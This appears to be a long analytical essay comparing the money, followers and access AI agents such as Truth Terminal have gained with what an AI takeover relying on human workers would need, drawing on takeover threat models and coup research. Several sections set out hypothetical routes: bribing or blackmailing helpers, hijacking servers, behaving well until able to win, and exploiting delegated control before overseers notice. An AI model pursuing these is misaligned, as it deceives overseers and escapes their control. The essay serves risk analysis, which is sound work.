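# How the resources AI systems have obtained compare with what a takeover would need

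## What is being compared, and how an AI's gains are counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take many steps towards a goal, such as browsing websites, running code and sending payments. Since 2024 a few agents have gained money, large followings and access to other people's computers. These gains are relevant to a long-standing worry in AI safety that AI systems might one day seize power from people. An AI that still relied on human workers would need a way to get them to act for it, and money, followers and access are the obvious candidates.

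The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a bot that the artist and researcher Andy Ayrey built to post on X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*). According to dev.by's *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*, crypto wallets linked to the bot and to Ayrey were worth up to $66 million at their peak. The article does not give separate figures for the two.

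The wallets' reported peak of $66 million is a fortune for a person but very little for a state. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), puts the world's military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion and that of the United States at $954 billion. At the American rate, $66 million lasts about 36 minutes. Even Guyana spent $248 million on its military that year, and Somalia spent $199 million. Somalia's military budget is three times the wallets' reported peak and is renewed every year, but it has not given the government secure control of one poor country. SIPRI notes that al-Shabab, the armed group the government is fighting, has gradually extended its control over parts of Somalia.

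Military budgets are only a rough measure of what a takeover would need. Someone seizing a government need not match its army's spending, since soldiers can change sides or stay in barracks. The budgets indicate the scale of what a new ruler would have to win over or neutralise, but not how much that would cost.

### Why dependence on people matters

AI systems run on chips in data centres, and they depend on people to make the chips, keep the power on and repair what breaks. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures what AI models can do), has tried to define when this dependence would end. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she describes self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

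That condition is demanding because the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and to grow they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Cotra's definition also depends on what people have installed, so an AI that could run a power station by remote control does not qualify if people still do the maintenance and the robots to replace them do not exist.

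The time before AIs become self-sufficient can seem safe because, as Cotra points out, AIs that killed everyone too early would also destroy themselves. Estimates of how long this period might last differ widely. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated the question with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gave a median of fifty.

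But an AI could rule people it depended on, as human rulers do with farmers, soldiers and mechanics. It might pay, persuade or threaten people to work for it, and replace them with robots later. Cotra grants that AIs could plausibly seize power worldwide and hold it firmly while still needing people for essential physical jobs. She gives no probability for this, and she adds that nobody should wait for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. In the conversation with Lee, she says that once an AI population needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors would start to matter a great deal, though the two disagree about whether the number could fall that low.

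Here, "takeover without robots" means that an AI or group of AIs gains lasting control over human institutions while people still do the physical work, a possibility Cotra grants. She prefers not to forecast "takeover" directly, because what counts as one is confusing. An AI that throws a government into chaos for a week would not count, because it has not gained lasting control. Nor would an AI that runs one company's budget, because controlling a firm is far from controlling the army, the courts and the businesses that own the data centres. A general who uses AI to stage a coup and then stays in charge is a human dictator, so that would not count either. Robots can exist in this scenario, as long as the AIs could not manage without people doing physical work.

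Neither condition implies the other. A takeover without robots would by definition come before self-sufficiency, and self-sufficient AI could exist for decades under firm human control.

### Wallets, tokens and market capitalization

Much of the evidence about AI wealth concerns cryptocurrency. A bank account needs a legal person behind it, whereas a crypto wallet needs only software. Anyone can send funds to a wallet's public address, but sending them out requires its secret key. Whoever has the key therefore controls the money, regardless of whose name is on the account.

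A token is a unit of a cryptocurrency, and anyone can issue a new kind on an existing network within minutes. Agent tokens are tokens that their issuers or buyers associate with a particular AI agent or a platform for such agents. A token's market capitalization is the price in the latest trade multiplied by the number of tokens in existence.

Newspaper headlines often confuse a token's market capitalization with the agent's wealth, which can be hundreds of times smaller. GOAT, a token an anonymous developer created around Truth Terminal's jokes, had reached $0.85 by late October 2024. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, gives its market capitalization at that price as almost $900 million. The bot's own wallet held about 1.93 million of the roughly one billion GOAT, worth $1.6 million, and other people owned the rest.

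Even the smaller figure assumes a buyer at the latest price. Small tokens often trade against a pool, which is a program holding a stock of the token and a stock of some other currency. In the commonest design the program keeps the product of the two stocks constant, so each sale pushes the price down for the next. If the pool holds *x* tokens and someone sells *s* tokens into it, the seller receives this share of what the holding was worth on paper, before fees:

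$$\frac{x}{x+s}$$

Someone who sells as many tokens as the pool already holds gets half. Someone who sells nine times as many gets a tenth.

### Counting rules

The paper value of a holding is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. Its sale value is the money the holder would receive by selling it. In February 2026 a crypto trading bot, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent all its tokens to a stranger on X (Sikder, 2026, *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*). Strangers had given the bot these tokens, which made up 5% of all those in existence and were worth about $250,000 on paper. ForkLog reports that the recipient sold them for about $40,000, because there were so few buyers that the sale itself pushed the price down.

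That is 16 cents on the dollar, but the same discount wouldn't be right everywhere. The token's price soon began climbing again, so a slower seller might have done better. Truth Terminal held about 0.2% of the GOAT supply, and the market for it was much busier. Lazar guessed at the time that the bot could probably have sold its holding for a good part of its paper value. It makes sense to use the proceeds where there was a sale, and otherwise to label the figure as paper value and compare the size of the holding with the size of its market.

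Computing costs must also be deducted from an AI's income. An agent uses processor time at every step, and somebody pays for it. If an agent earns $100 from work that costs $150 in computing, it has lost $50. Often the developer pays for the computing, and then part of the AI's apparent success is a subsidy that the developer can stop. Only profit after computing costs matters for a takeover, since only that could hire people or pay for more computing.

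Andreessen's $50,000 was a one-time payment. It could have paid five people $10,000 each for a year, with nothing left for a second year. SIPRI's figures are annual, and a state has to raise the money again each year to keep paying its soldiers. Comparing a bot's highest-ever balance with one year of a military budget therefore overstates the bot's relative resources.

Followers are the easiest gain to overcount. Following an account takes one click. Sending it money is a bigger commitment, running an errand for it takes an afternoon, and breaking the law for it could mean years in prison. A follower count is therefore a loose upper limit on the number of people who might do any of these things. People's motives also matter. dev.by reports that GOAT's price shot up after Truth Terminal endorsed it, so anyone who held GOAT had a selfish reason to keep the bot friendly and in the news. That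 support is real while the price is rising, but I would not expect much of it to last if the bot asked for something that cost its supporters money.

The rule about control changes the most totals. Newspapers called Truth Terminal a millionaire, but Lazar notes that it could act only through Ayrey, so trying to trick the bot into transferring its funds was pointless. Ayrey has admitted that the bot is semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that when Andreessen asked where to send his gift of bitcoin, the bot made up an address and Ayrey had to create a real wallet. In 2025 Ayrey registered a non-profit, Truth Collective, to manage the assets.

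The bot could spend money when Ayrey agreed. MDZ reports that it paid him $1,000 of the gift for access to an image generator, so the article's conclusion that the bot cannot spend a cent goes slightly too far. The useful test is whether a person can block the payment, and legal ownership is a poor guide to that. A firm might let an AI purchasing agent place orders worth millions from the firm's account. This is delegated control, the power to direct resources that people or firms own and have given an AI permission to use. Such an agent can move far more money than Truth Terminal could while owning nothing, but the firm can withdraw the permission. Resources that an AI can direct without any human's consent are a smaller and more worrying category, which can include stolen funds and hijacked computers.

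Counting this strictly could understate an AI's gains. In a takeover without robots, every physical act goes through a person, so an AI that can act only through Ayrey might still control the money. Lazar calls Ayrey the agent's agent, who consults the bot and then acts on its behalf. If a human helper did whatever an AI asked, the AI would effectively control the money. But the evidence suggests that Ayrey didn't simply obey the bot, since he filtered out racist posts and chose which messages it replied to. A helper counts as an AI's resource to the extent that he would carry out requests he disliked, and the Truth Terminal story doesn't show whether Ayrey would.

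### One invented case, scored several ways

Suppose a developer runs a bot, Finch, which posts jokes to 200,000 followers. Forty of them send it a combined 10 million units of a token that has 100 million units in existence and last traded at 10 cents. The pool where the token trades holds 2 million tokens and $200,000. Finch's computing costs $60,000 a year. The developer keeps the key to Finch's wallet and approves every payment.

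| What is counted | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Market capitalization of the token | $10 million |
| Paper value of Finch's holding | $1 million |
| Sale value, selling everything into the pool | about $167,000 |
| Sale value less one year's computing | about $107,000 |
| Second year, if no more gifts arrive | a loss of $60,000 |
| Money Finch can move without the developer's consent | $0 |

The pool holds 2 million tokens and Finch sells 10 million, so by the formula above, the proceeds are 2/12, or one sixth, of the paper value. The count of supporters also falls, from 200,000 followers to 40 people who gave something, none of whom has yet done any work for the bot.

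It is true both that Finch has a million dollars and that it has nothing, but the second would stop being true if the developer handed over the key. Finch could then sell the existing tokens, pay its bills for the year and have about $107,000 left to spend as it liked.

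## Estimates of what a takeover without robots would require

The best-known arguments about AI takeover don't estimate how much money it would cost. They were mostly meant to show that a takeover could happen, and they differ on which resource would decide the outcome. For Holden Karnofsky it is the number of AIs, for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares it is intelligence, and for researchers who study coups it is control over the people and systems that enforce a government's orders. Most of these accounts include money, but mainly as a way to get something else.

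### Karnofsky's population of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He doesn't discuss whether they would want to. The AIs he describes can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and his argument doesn't rely on superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's. If they won, it would be because they outnumbered people and had more resources.

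His estimate of their number relies on training a model being far more expensive than running it. A developer who has just finished training still has the computers, and can use them to run copies. Karnofsky measures the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. Both figures come from his reading of an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which tried to forecast how much computing such a system would need. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time:

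$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The computing power that trained the system could instead run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky points out that this is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

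The result is sensitive to both inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing in the central estimate of Cotra's report, and substituting that estimate alone would cut the population to about 30 million. He says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would make the total larger, because training would also require much more computing. His comparison with human workers is conservative in one respect. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year and a full-time employee works roughly 2,000, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people.

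But these copies would run on a developer's computers, and an AI acting for itself would have to obtain computers. If each copy needed one chip rented at $2 an hour, a year would cost $17,520 per copy and about $5.3 trillion for 300 million copies, nearly twice the world's military spending in 2025. The wallets linked to Truth Terminal and Andy Ayrey reached $66 million on paper, which would pay for fewer than 4,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's example is set around 2036, when computing may be much cheaper, but at a hundredth of the price, all 300 million copies would still cost about $53 billion a year.

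Karnofsky expects the copies to pay for this themselves. Each might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader, and they could spend their earnings on more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. But he doesn't estimate the profit per copy, and without that it is impossible to tell whether a small group of AIs would grow or run out of money.

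People could respond by switching off the servers, which Karnofsky accepts would make things harder for the AIs. He says they would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run computers without the risk of being shut down. They might persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting it for them. They might also exploit security holes in a company's servers and use the machines for themselves while appearing to work for the company. He thinks a "relatively modest" amount of property could house a huge population of AIs, but he gives no figure for the property or the number of human helpers.

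Karnofsky also considers a world in which people have deliberately created very few human-level AIs. In that world, one AI might hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start earning money. It would need very little to start, so its success would depend almost entirely on growth. Spare computing power would be plentiful, and he describes the situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

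Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, finds the last stage of this story the hardest to believe. In a comment there, he imagines giving an AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, and asks how it would build an army able to defeat everyone else. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some of them would report it. Building on a remote Pacific island would require ports and airports first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce a lot of small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

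A trillion dollars is slightly more than the United States spends on its military in a year, and about 15,000 times the wallets' reported peak. If Lee is right, even that would not buy a takeover, because the AI couldn't spend it on weapons without someone noticing. His objection is convincing against an AI that tries to build an army from nothing, but less so against one that tries to win over an existing army, which already has its permits, factories and soldiers. Karnofsky allows for something like this when he suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders or make a deal with a government. That part of his argument is closest to a takeover without robots, since the later stages include robot factories and advanced weapons.

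Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs cooperate against people. Without that assumption, most of the 300 million copies might be working for their owners, and some would be looking for the rogue ones. He argues that a balance of power between AIs doesn't help if they share goals that conflict with ours. That is true, but it means his number only measures the AIs' strength if nearly all of them are on the same side.

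### Intelligence in place of resources

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that its starting resources would hardly matter because it could work out how to get whatever else it needed.

One of their parables, which Scott Alexander quotes in his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, illustrates the point. Several gods are competing to have their species dominate the Earth. The god of the early hominids announces that he is about to win, which baffles the others because his apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god objects that an animal can't think its way into orbit and would need a metabolism that makes rocket fuel. People did reach orbit, by building plants to make the fuel that their bodies couldn't.

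The parable shows that a species can start with very little and use intelligence to get far more. But hominids had hands, and they took about two million years. An AI without robots would have to rely on people for physical work, which again raises the question of how many people it would need and what it would have to offer them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think new technology could make this stage very short. As Lee reports in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, and they expect a sufficiently capable AI to design factories that work on similar principles. If that worked, the AI would soon stop depending on people. It would still need somebody to make the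 first DNA and run the first experiments, so even in this scenario it would first need some money, a laboratory and people who don't realise what they are helping to build.

Lee thinks Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate how much the starting position matters. They often use chess as an example, but chess players begin with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would begin at what Lee calls a "massive material disadvantage" to governments and large companies. A very strong chess player can start without a queen and still beat a beginner, so the disagreement is about how large a handicap intelligence can overcome. Neither side has a way to measure that limit for something as complicated as seizing a government.

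Lee also argues that being clever can't replace trying things out. Battles and elections are too complex to predict from first principles, and experiments take time and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can't control AI because nobody can predict what such a complex training process will produce, and Lee thinks that living things and societies might be similarly unpredictable to a superintelligence. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could design a new organism in a week and have it work the first time. It doesn't rule out an AI succeeding by learning from many failed attempts, though each attempt would give people another chance to notice.

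Lee's historical example is weaker. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power, and less brilliant politicians stayed in charge. Lee concludes that intelligence had to be combined with the state's resources. That seems right for building an atomic bomb, but neither man was trying to take over, so their lack of power is little evidence of what someone equally brilliant could have done if he had tried.

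People could also get advice from other AIs. Lee expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and he thinks rival laboratories would release models of similar ability within a few months. The best AI would then face a large number of people advised by the second-best one. Karnofsky instead assumes that AIs cooperate, and the choice between these assumptions probably changes the required resources more than anything else in the debate. A rogue AI facing only people might need just a few servers and helpers, while one facing equally capable AIs would also have to overcome a huge disadvantage in computers and money.

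Other critics object to how the book treats intelligence. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which combines understanding with acting. That definition almost guarantees that the more intelligent side wins, since an AI that understood politics perfectly but couldn't get anyone to obey it would not count as very intelligent. The definition is useful for some purposes, but it doesn't specify how much an AI must already control before its understanding can have an effect.

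In *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add material to their chapter "We'd Lose" on why it would be so risky to try to contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs. This material supports a claim about very capable systems and does not estimate what a weaker AI would need. Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions that the book leaves open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company works on automating labour, complain that a book with such a title ought to be filled with evidence.

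Truth Terminal is weak evidence on this question, because the bot attracted gifts without having to overcome anyone trying to stop it.

### Coups and the people who can refuse

Someone who wants to take over a country needs the cooperation of other people, who may refuse to give it. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, clerks may refuse to process an order, and engineers may cut off a broadcast. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work.

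"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three developments that could let a small group seize power. The head of a government or company might replace staff with AIs loyal only to him. Somebody might secretly train AIs to serve his interests while they appear to serve everyone's, and these AIs might then spread through the government and the army. Or a small group might have sole access to AIs exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In all three cases, the plotters need control of important systems and loyal AIs running them. Money plays only a small part, because the state has already paid for the soldiers, computers and weapons.

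Davidson and his co-authors focus mainly on human plotters, but an AI with its own goals could use the same systems. If an army let AI handle its communications, intelligence and orders, an AI secretly loyal to itself would be in much the same position as one secretly loyal to a general.

In a takeover without robots, people would still drive the tanks and guard the ministries, and they could refuse to take part. An AI could send them false orders or hide what other units were doing, but it could not simply replace them. The takeover would therefore depend more on the loyalty of human soldiers than a coup with automated weapons would.

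The safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose follow from this view. They want developers to make AIs refuse to help with coups, to check them for secret loyalties, and to give several groups access to the most powerful systems so that no single group has a monopoly. These measures are meant to prevent an AI from being trusted with the wrong job, and none of them would limit how much money it could hold.

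### How many people an AI regime would depend on

The closest thing to a published figure for how many human helpers AIs would need comes from the 2026 conversation between Cotra and Lee. Cotra asks Lee to imagine an AI population that relies on a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. They wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do, and they don't need to know how to run a chip factory because the AI supplies that knowledge. She asks whether this might be possible many years before AIs could manage without people.

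Lee agrees that something like a takeover without robots could come a decade or more earlier, as long as the people involved were willing, which he hopes they wouldn't be. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He says that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could use bad robots instead and repair them every week.

Cotra then says she means millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people filling in the gaps. Lee still says no, because some of the remaining jobs would be in mines, forests and crawl spaces all over the world, and a worker in one place can't fix something in another. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He is now less sure of the total, and says he doesn't know whether it is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

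Cotra and Lee have very different forecasts, but they are closer on the present. Cotra's informed guess is that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, though neither has counted. Cotra says she would like somebody to go through the whole process of making and powering AI, work out what people do at each step, and track how the number changes.

The number of people needed to sustain AIs is a different threshold from the number needed to seize power. A group that takes over a government doesn't first hire all the country's farmers and electricians. Most of them keep working because they need their wages, and their employers keep paying them. An AI that gained control of a state would likewise inherit a workforce. Paying 20 million people $10,000 each from its own funds would cost $200 billion a year, but a ruler would pay them out of what they produced.

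Tens of millions of people are also a small share of humanity, so an AI could depend on people and still be indifferent to nearly all of them. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, and even 90 million people would be less than 2% of that.

The number of workers an AI needs affects whether it could keep power. Workers who can't be replaced can strike, and the AI would have to pay, persuade or frighten enough of them to carry on. AI Impacts argues that getting all the necessary workers to cooperate looks much harder than persuading a small group chosen for the purpose, because the workers live in many countries and probably have many different beliefs. The chip industry would be especially difficult because each step in the supply chain has only a few important companies, in different parts of the world, and much of what their engineers know has never been written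 down.

Lee makes the same point by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. A few thousand specialists could therefore have more bargaining power than millions of other workers. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AIs on this kind of knowledge, and that more capable AIs might learn it by experiment.

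An AI that seized power would need the electricity workers immediately, because power stations need attention every day. It would have a few years to win over the chip-makers or find a way to do without them, because AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. The first step would therefore be easier than if the AI needed all the tens of millions of workers at once, but a takeover could look successful for several years and then fail.

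### Control that people have already handed over

An AI with delegated control of a laboratory, a firm or an army might not need to own anything to take over. Comparing an AI's bank balance with the cost of a takeover is relevant only if the AI has to acquire the resources itself, which may not be the case. If it doesn't, Truth Terminal's wealth would be almost irrelevant, because the danger would come from AIs that have no money or followers of their own.

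Karnofsky expects that, by default, AIs would become powerful mainly because people make them numerous and influential for profit. Companies would use AIs in high-level decisions, and perhaps to operate vehicles and military drones. AIs that wanted power would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning, as rebels often do before a civil war, so they would have no reason to build up a fortune that would look suspicious.

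Cotra also predicts, in Planned Obsolescence, that once AIs can handle every part of their own production, AI companies and chip-makers will race to let them do it. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years. Past predictions of restraint have held up poorly. Alexander recalls that in about 2005 people said nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI access to the internet or let it interact with a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares still answer these objections in their book, but Alexander thinks "lol" would now be enough.

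The best figures on delegation come from AI companies. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

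The second figure is more relevant to control than the first, because leading a piece of work implies more discretion than writing code. A programmer can write most of a company's code without having any say in what it builds, and the share of code written doesn't measure how carefully anyone checks it. Even so, Anthropic says that people supervise the work Claude leads, and it used its own models to produce the ratings, so outsiders should treat the 26% with caution. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also needed human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

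Delegation is also spreading outside the laboratories. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. These percentages count a company that lets an agent answer customers' emails the same as one that lets an agent place orders. None of these figures covers armies, where delegated control would be most useful to an AI trying to seize power.

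An owner can take back an AI agent's permission to use the owner's money or computers. A firm can cancel the agent's passwords, stop its payments or turn off the computers, and it keeps records of what the agent does. This suggests that an AI that directs a billion dollars of someone else's money is much weaker than one that has a billion dollars of its own. The argument works well for ordinary mistakes. If a purchasing agent orders too much steel, somebody will see the invoice and stop the order.

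People's ability to withdraw an AI's permissions is less reassuring if the AI is trying to avoid being stopped. To withdraw permission, someone has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and be willing to accept the consequences. The AIs Karnofsky describes would make problems harder to notice by making their work look normal. Accepting the consequences also gets harder as companies depend more on AI. A laboratory that shut down the system writing most of its code would fall behind its competitors, so its managers would have a strong incentive to decide that a worrying incident was just a bug.

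The amount an AI could divert also depends on how much it can move in a day and how long people take to catch it. If an agent can place $1 million of orders a day and someone notices on the third day, the firm loses about $3 million, whatever its total budget. Quick detection limits the damage from a theft, but a coup can be over within a day or two, so the AI might only need its permissions to last that long.

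Lee accepts much of this. In the discussion on Understanding AI, he says it is "totally plausible" that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. He proposes not giving AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure. Another reader objects that society would then have to give up many of the benefits of automation. If the reader is right, society could still adopt Lee's safeguard but might abandon it under commercial and military competition.

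The same discussion includes a version of delegated control that needs no access to weapons. One commenter points out that Amazon warehouse workers pack whatever items the computer assigns them, and that drivers follow directions from Google Maps. An AI that took over those systems could direct many people without recruiting any of them. Lee replies that he can't see how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. He is right that the commenter leaves out most of the steps. People follow a map because it usually gets them where they want to go, and they would stop if it directed them to attack a government building.

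Comparisons based on what AIs own leave out the control people delegate to them, which is their most serious gap. But delegated control wouldn't give an AI every other resource it needed. An AI running a laboratory's research would have access to computers and code, and perhaps to the files that contain the next AI model. It would still need another way to reach soldiers, officials and power-station workers. An AI that ran an army's communications would be much closer to power, even if it had no money to spend.

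### The routes side by side

| Route | Resource needed | Published number | Who disputes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying help | Money, and people willing to take it without reporting the buyer | No number exists for the cost of a takeover. Lee uses $1 trillion as an example of a sum that would not be enough to build a winning army | Cold Takes treats money as something AIs could earn quickly. Lee, on Understanding AI, thinks that authorities would notice how they spent it |
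| Persuasion | The cooperation of people in important positions, and later of the workers who keep the AIs running | No number exists for seizing power. For sustaining AIs, Cotra guesses tens of millions of people today and asks whether thousands might eventually do | Lee, in the conversation between Cotra and Lee, rejects thousands. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could easily win over everyone it needed |
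| Replication on rented or stolen computers | Computing power that people can't easily shut down | About 300 million copies for a year, using as much computing as it took to train the system. No number exists for how many copies would be enough | Lee, in Understanding AI, expects people to have the help of rival AIs. METR has analysed whether replication would work in practice |
| Delegated control | Permission to run important systems for long enough to use them | No number exists for how much control would be enough. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026 and led 26% of its AI research and development in August | Lee accepts the danger but thinks people can keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure |

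## What human groups have needed to seize power

Nobody has a figure for the resources an AI takeover would need, but people have tried to seize governments hundreds of times, and historians know roughly what many of them had when they started. Coups are the best-documented kind of attempt. They also resemble an AI takeover without robots, because a few plotters need almost everyone else to keep working.

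### Why soldiers go along with a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. According to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), Singh counts an event as a coup attempt if part of the state's army, police or security forces takes explicit action to overthrow the government. He considers the attempt successful if the government loses power for at least a week and a substantively different one replaces it.

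By that standard, 238 of the attempts (51%) succeeded, according to Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. Attempts led by higher-ranking officers succeeded much more often. Hale (2018) in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* gives Singh's success rates as almost 70% for generals, just over 40% for majors and colonels, and under 30% for junior officers, sergeants and corporals.

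Albrecht and colleagues find a wider gap in their own list of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. They sort officers by political position instead of rank, so a colonel who sits on the ruling junta counts as an insider and a general with no political power doesn't. Insiders succeeded in 76% of their attempts and other officers in 29%.

Singh's explanation is that most soldiers want to be on the winning side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that officers in Ghana told him their political beliefs had little to do with whom they backed. They joined whoever seemed more likely to win, to protect themselves and their men. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. So the plotters' main task is to convince the army that they have already won.

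Some invented numbers show why an officer's own opinion can matter so little. Suppose a major prefers the government. Backing it is worth 10 to him if it survives, and backing a coup that succeeds is worth 6. Backing the losing side costs him 20 either way, because he may go to prison. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, he should join when

$$6p - 20(1-p) > 10(1-p) - 20p$$

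which simplifies to *p* > 30/56, or about 54%. A major with no preference would join at 50%. The plotters don't have to change this man's politics. They only have to convince him that their chances are a bit better than even.

A group can need little force if it convinces others that it will win. In 1971 Turkey's commanders forced out the prime minister with a memorandum threatening a military takeover, though Hale says they had made no preparations for one. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the coup plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But according to Orbach, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old generals whose troops were deserting them. The plotters began to doubt that their own men would obey, and they called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

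### What the coup data imply about money

Money hardly appears in this account. The statistical case for Singh's theory relies on the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. A general's main asset is that thousands of people are used to obeying him. A rich outsider can't buy that habit directly, though he could try to bribe the general.

Singh's data don't show how often bribery by outsiders works, because his definition excludes mercenary attacks and conspiracies that are never acted on. Someone who offered a general a million dollars and was arrested that evening would not be in the data. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coups much later research starts from, likewise include only elites already in the state apparatus. The 51% is therefore the success rate of insiders who made an attempt. An outsider's chances are presumably much worse.

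Reviewers have also questioned the theory in *Seizing Power*. Sutton (2016) points out that generals may succeed more often because they command more force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, in which loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters even though the plotters controlled the messages reaching the army.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates the role of ideology and civilians. In February 1936, Japanese junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated political and military leaders, and occupied much of the area. Some senior officers seemed inclined to support them until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Most Japanese regarded the emperor as divine, so after his order nobody important could support the rebels, whatever they had thought of the rebels' chances.

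The Turkish coup attempt of 2016 is another problem for the theory. The plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, largely in line with Singh's advice, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) notes that the plotters had tanks and fighter planes but acted outside the chain of command, and it considers the overwhelming public response the most important reason they failed.

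It is also unclear whether coups are getting harder. Pew Research Center (2017) found that a quarter of the 24 attempts in the 2010s had succeeded, whereas Hale says the share of successes has risen as coups have become rarer. This is partly because researchers count coups differently. Of the lists that Albrecht and colleagues compare, one has 235 successes in 475 attempts for 1950 to 2017, and another has 210 in 530 for the same period.

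Of about 29 coups and attempts after 2010, 22 took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development ranking, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Most of the world's AI data centres are in the United States and China, which aren't in that tier. The fact that a coup takes few resources in a poor country with a history of coups is weak evidence about what it would take to seize either of those governments.

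### Rank, followers and money in separate hands

Lieutenant-Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka overthrew Fiji's elected government in May 1987, when about ten masked soldiers raided parliament. Mangnall reported in *Coup planned weeks in advance* that Rabuka had begun planning almost three weeks earlier and that his troops had trained specially for the raid. Only two officers were senior to him. Rabuka said that a coup had been "common talk" and that many Fijians expected one without knowing who would lead it. If Singh is right, that expectation helped him more than a large amount of money would have. But the raid didn't settle who would govern, and Rabuka staged a second coup in September.

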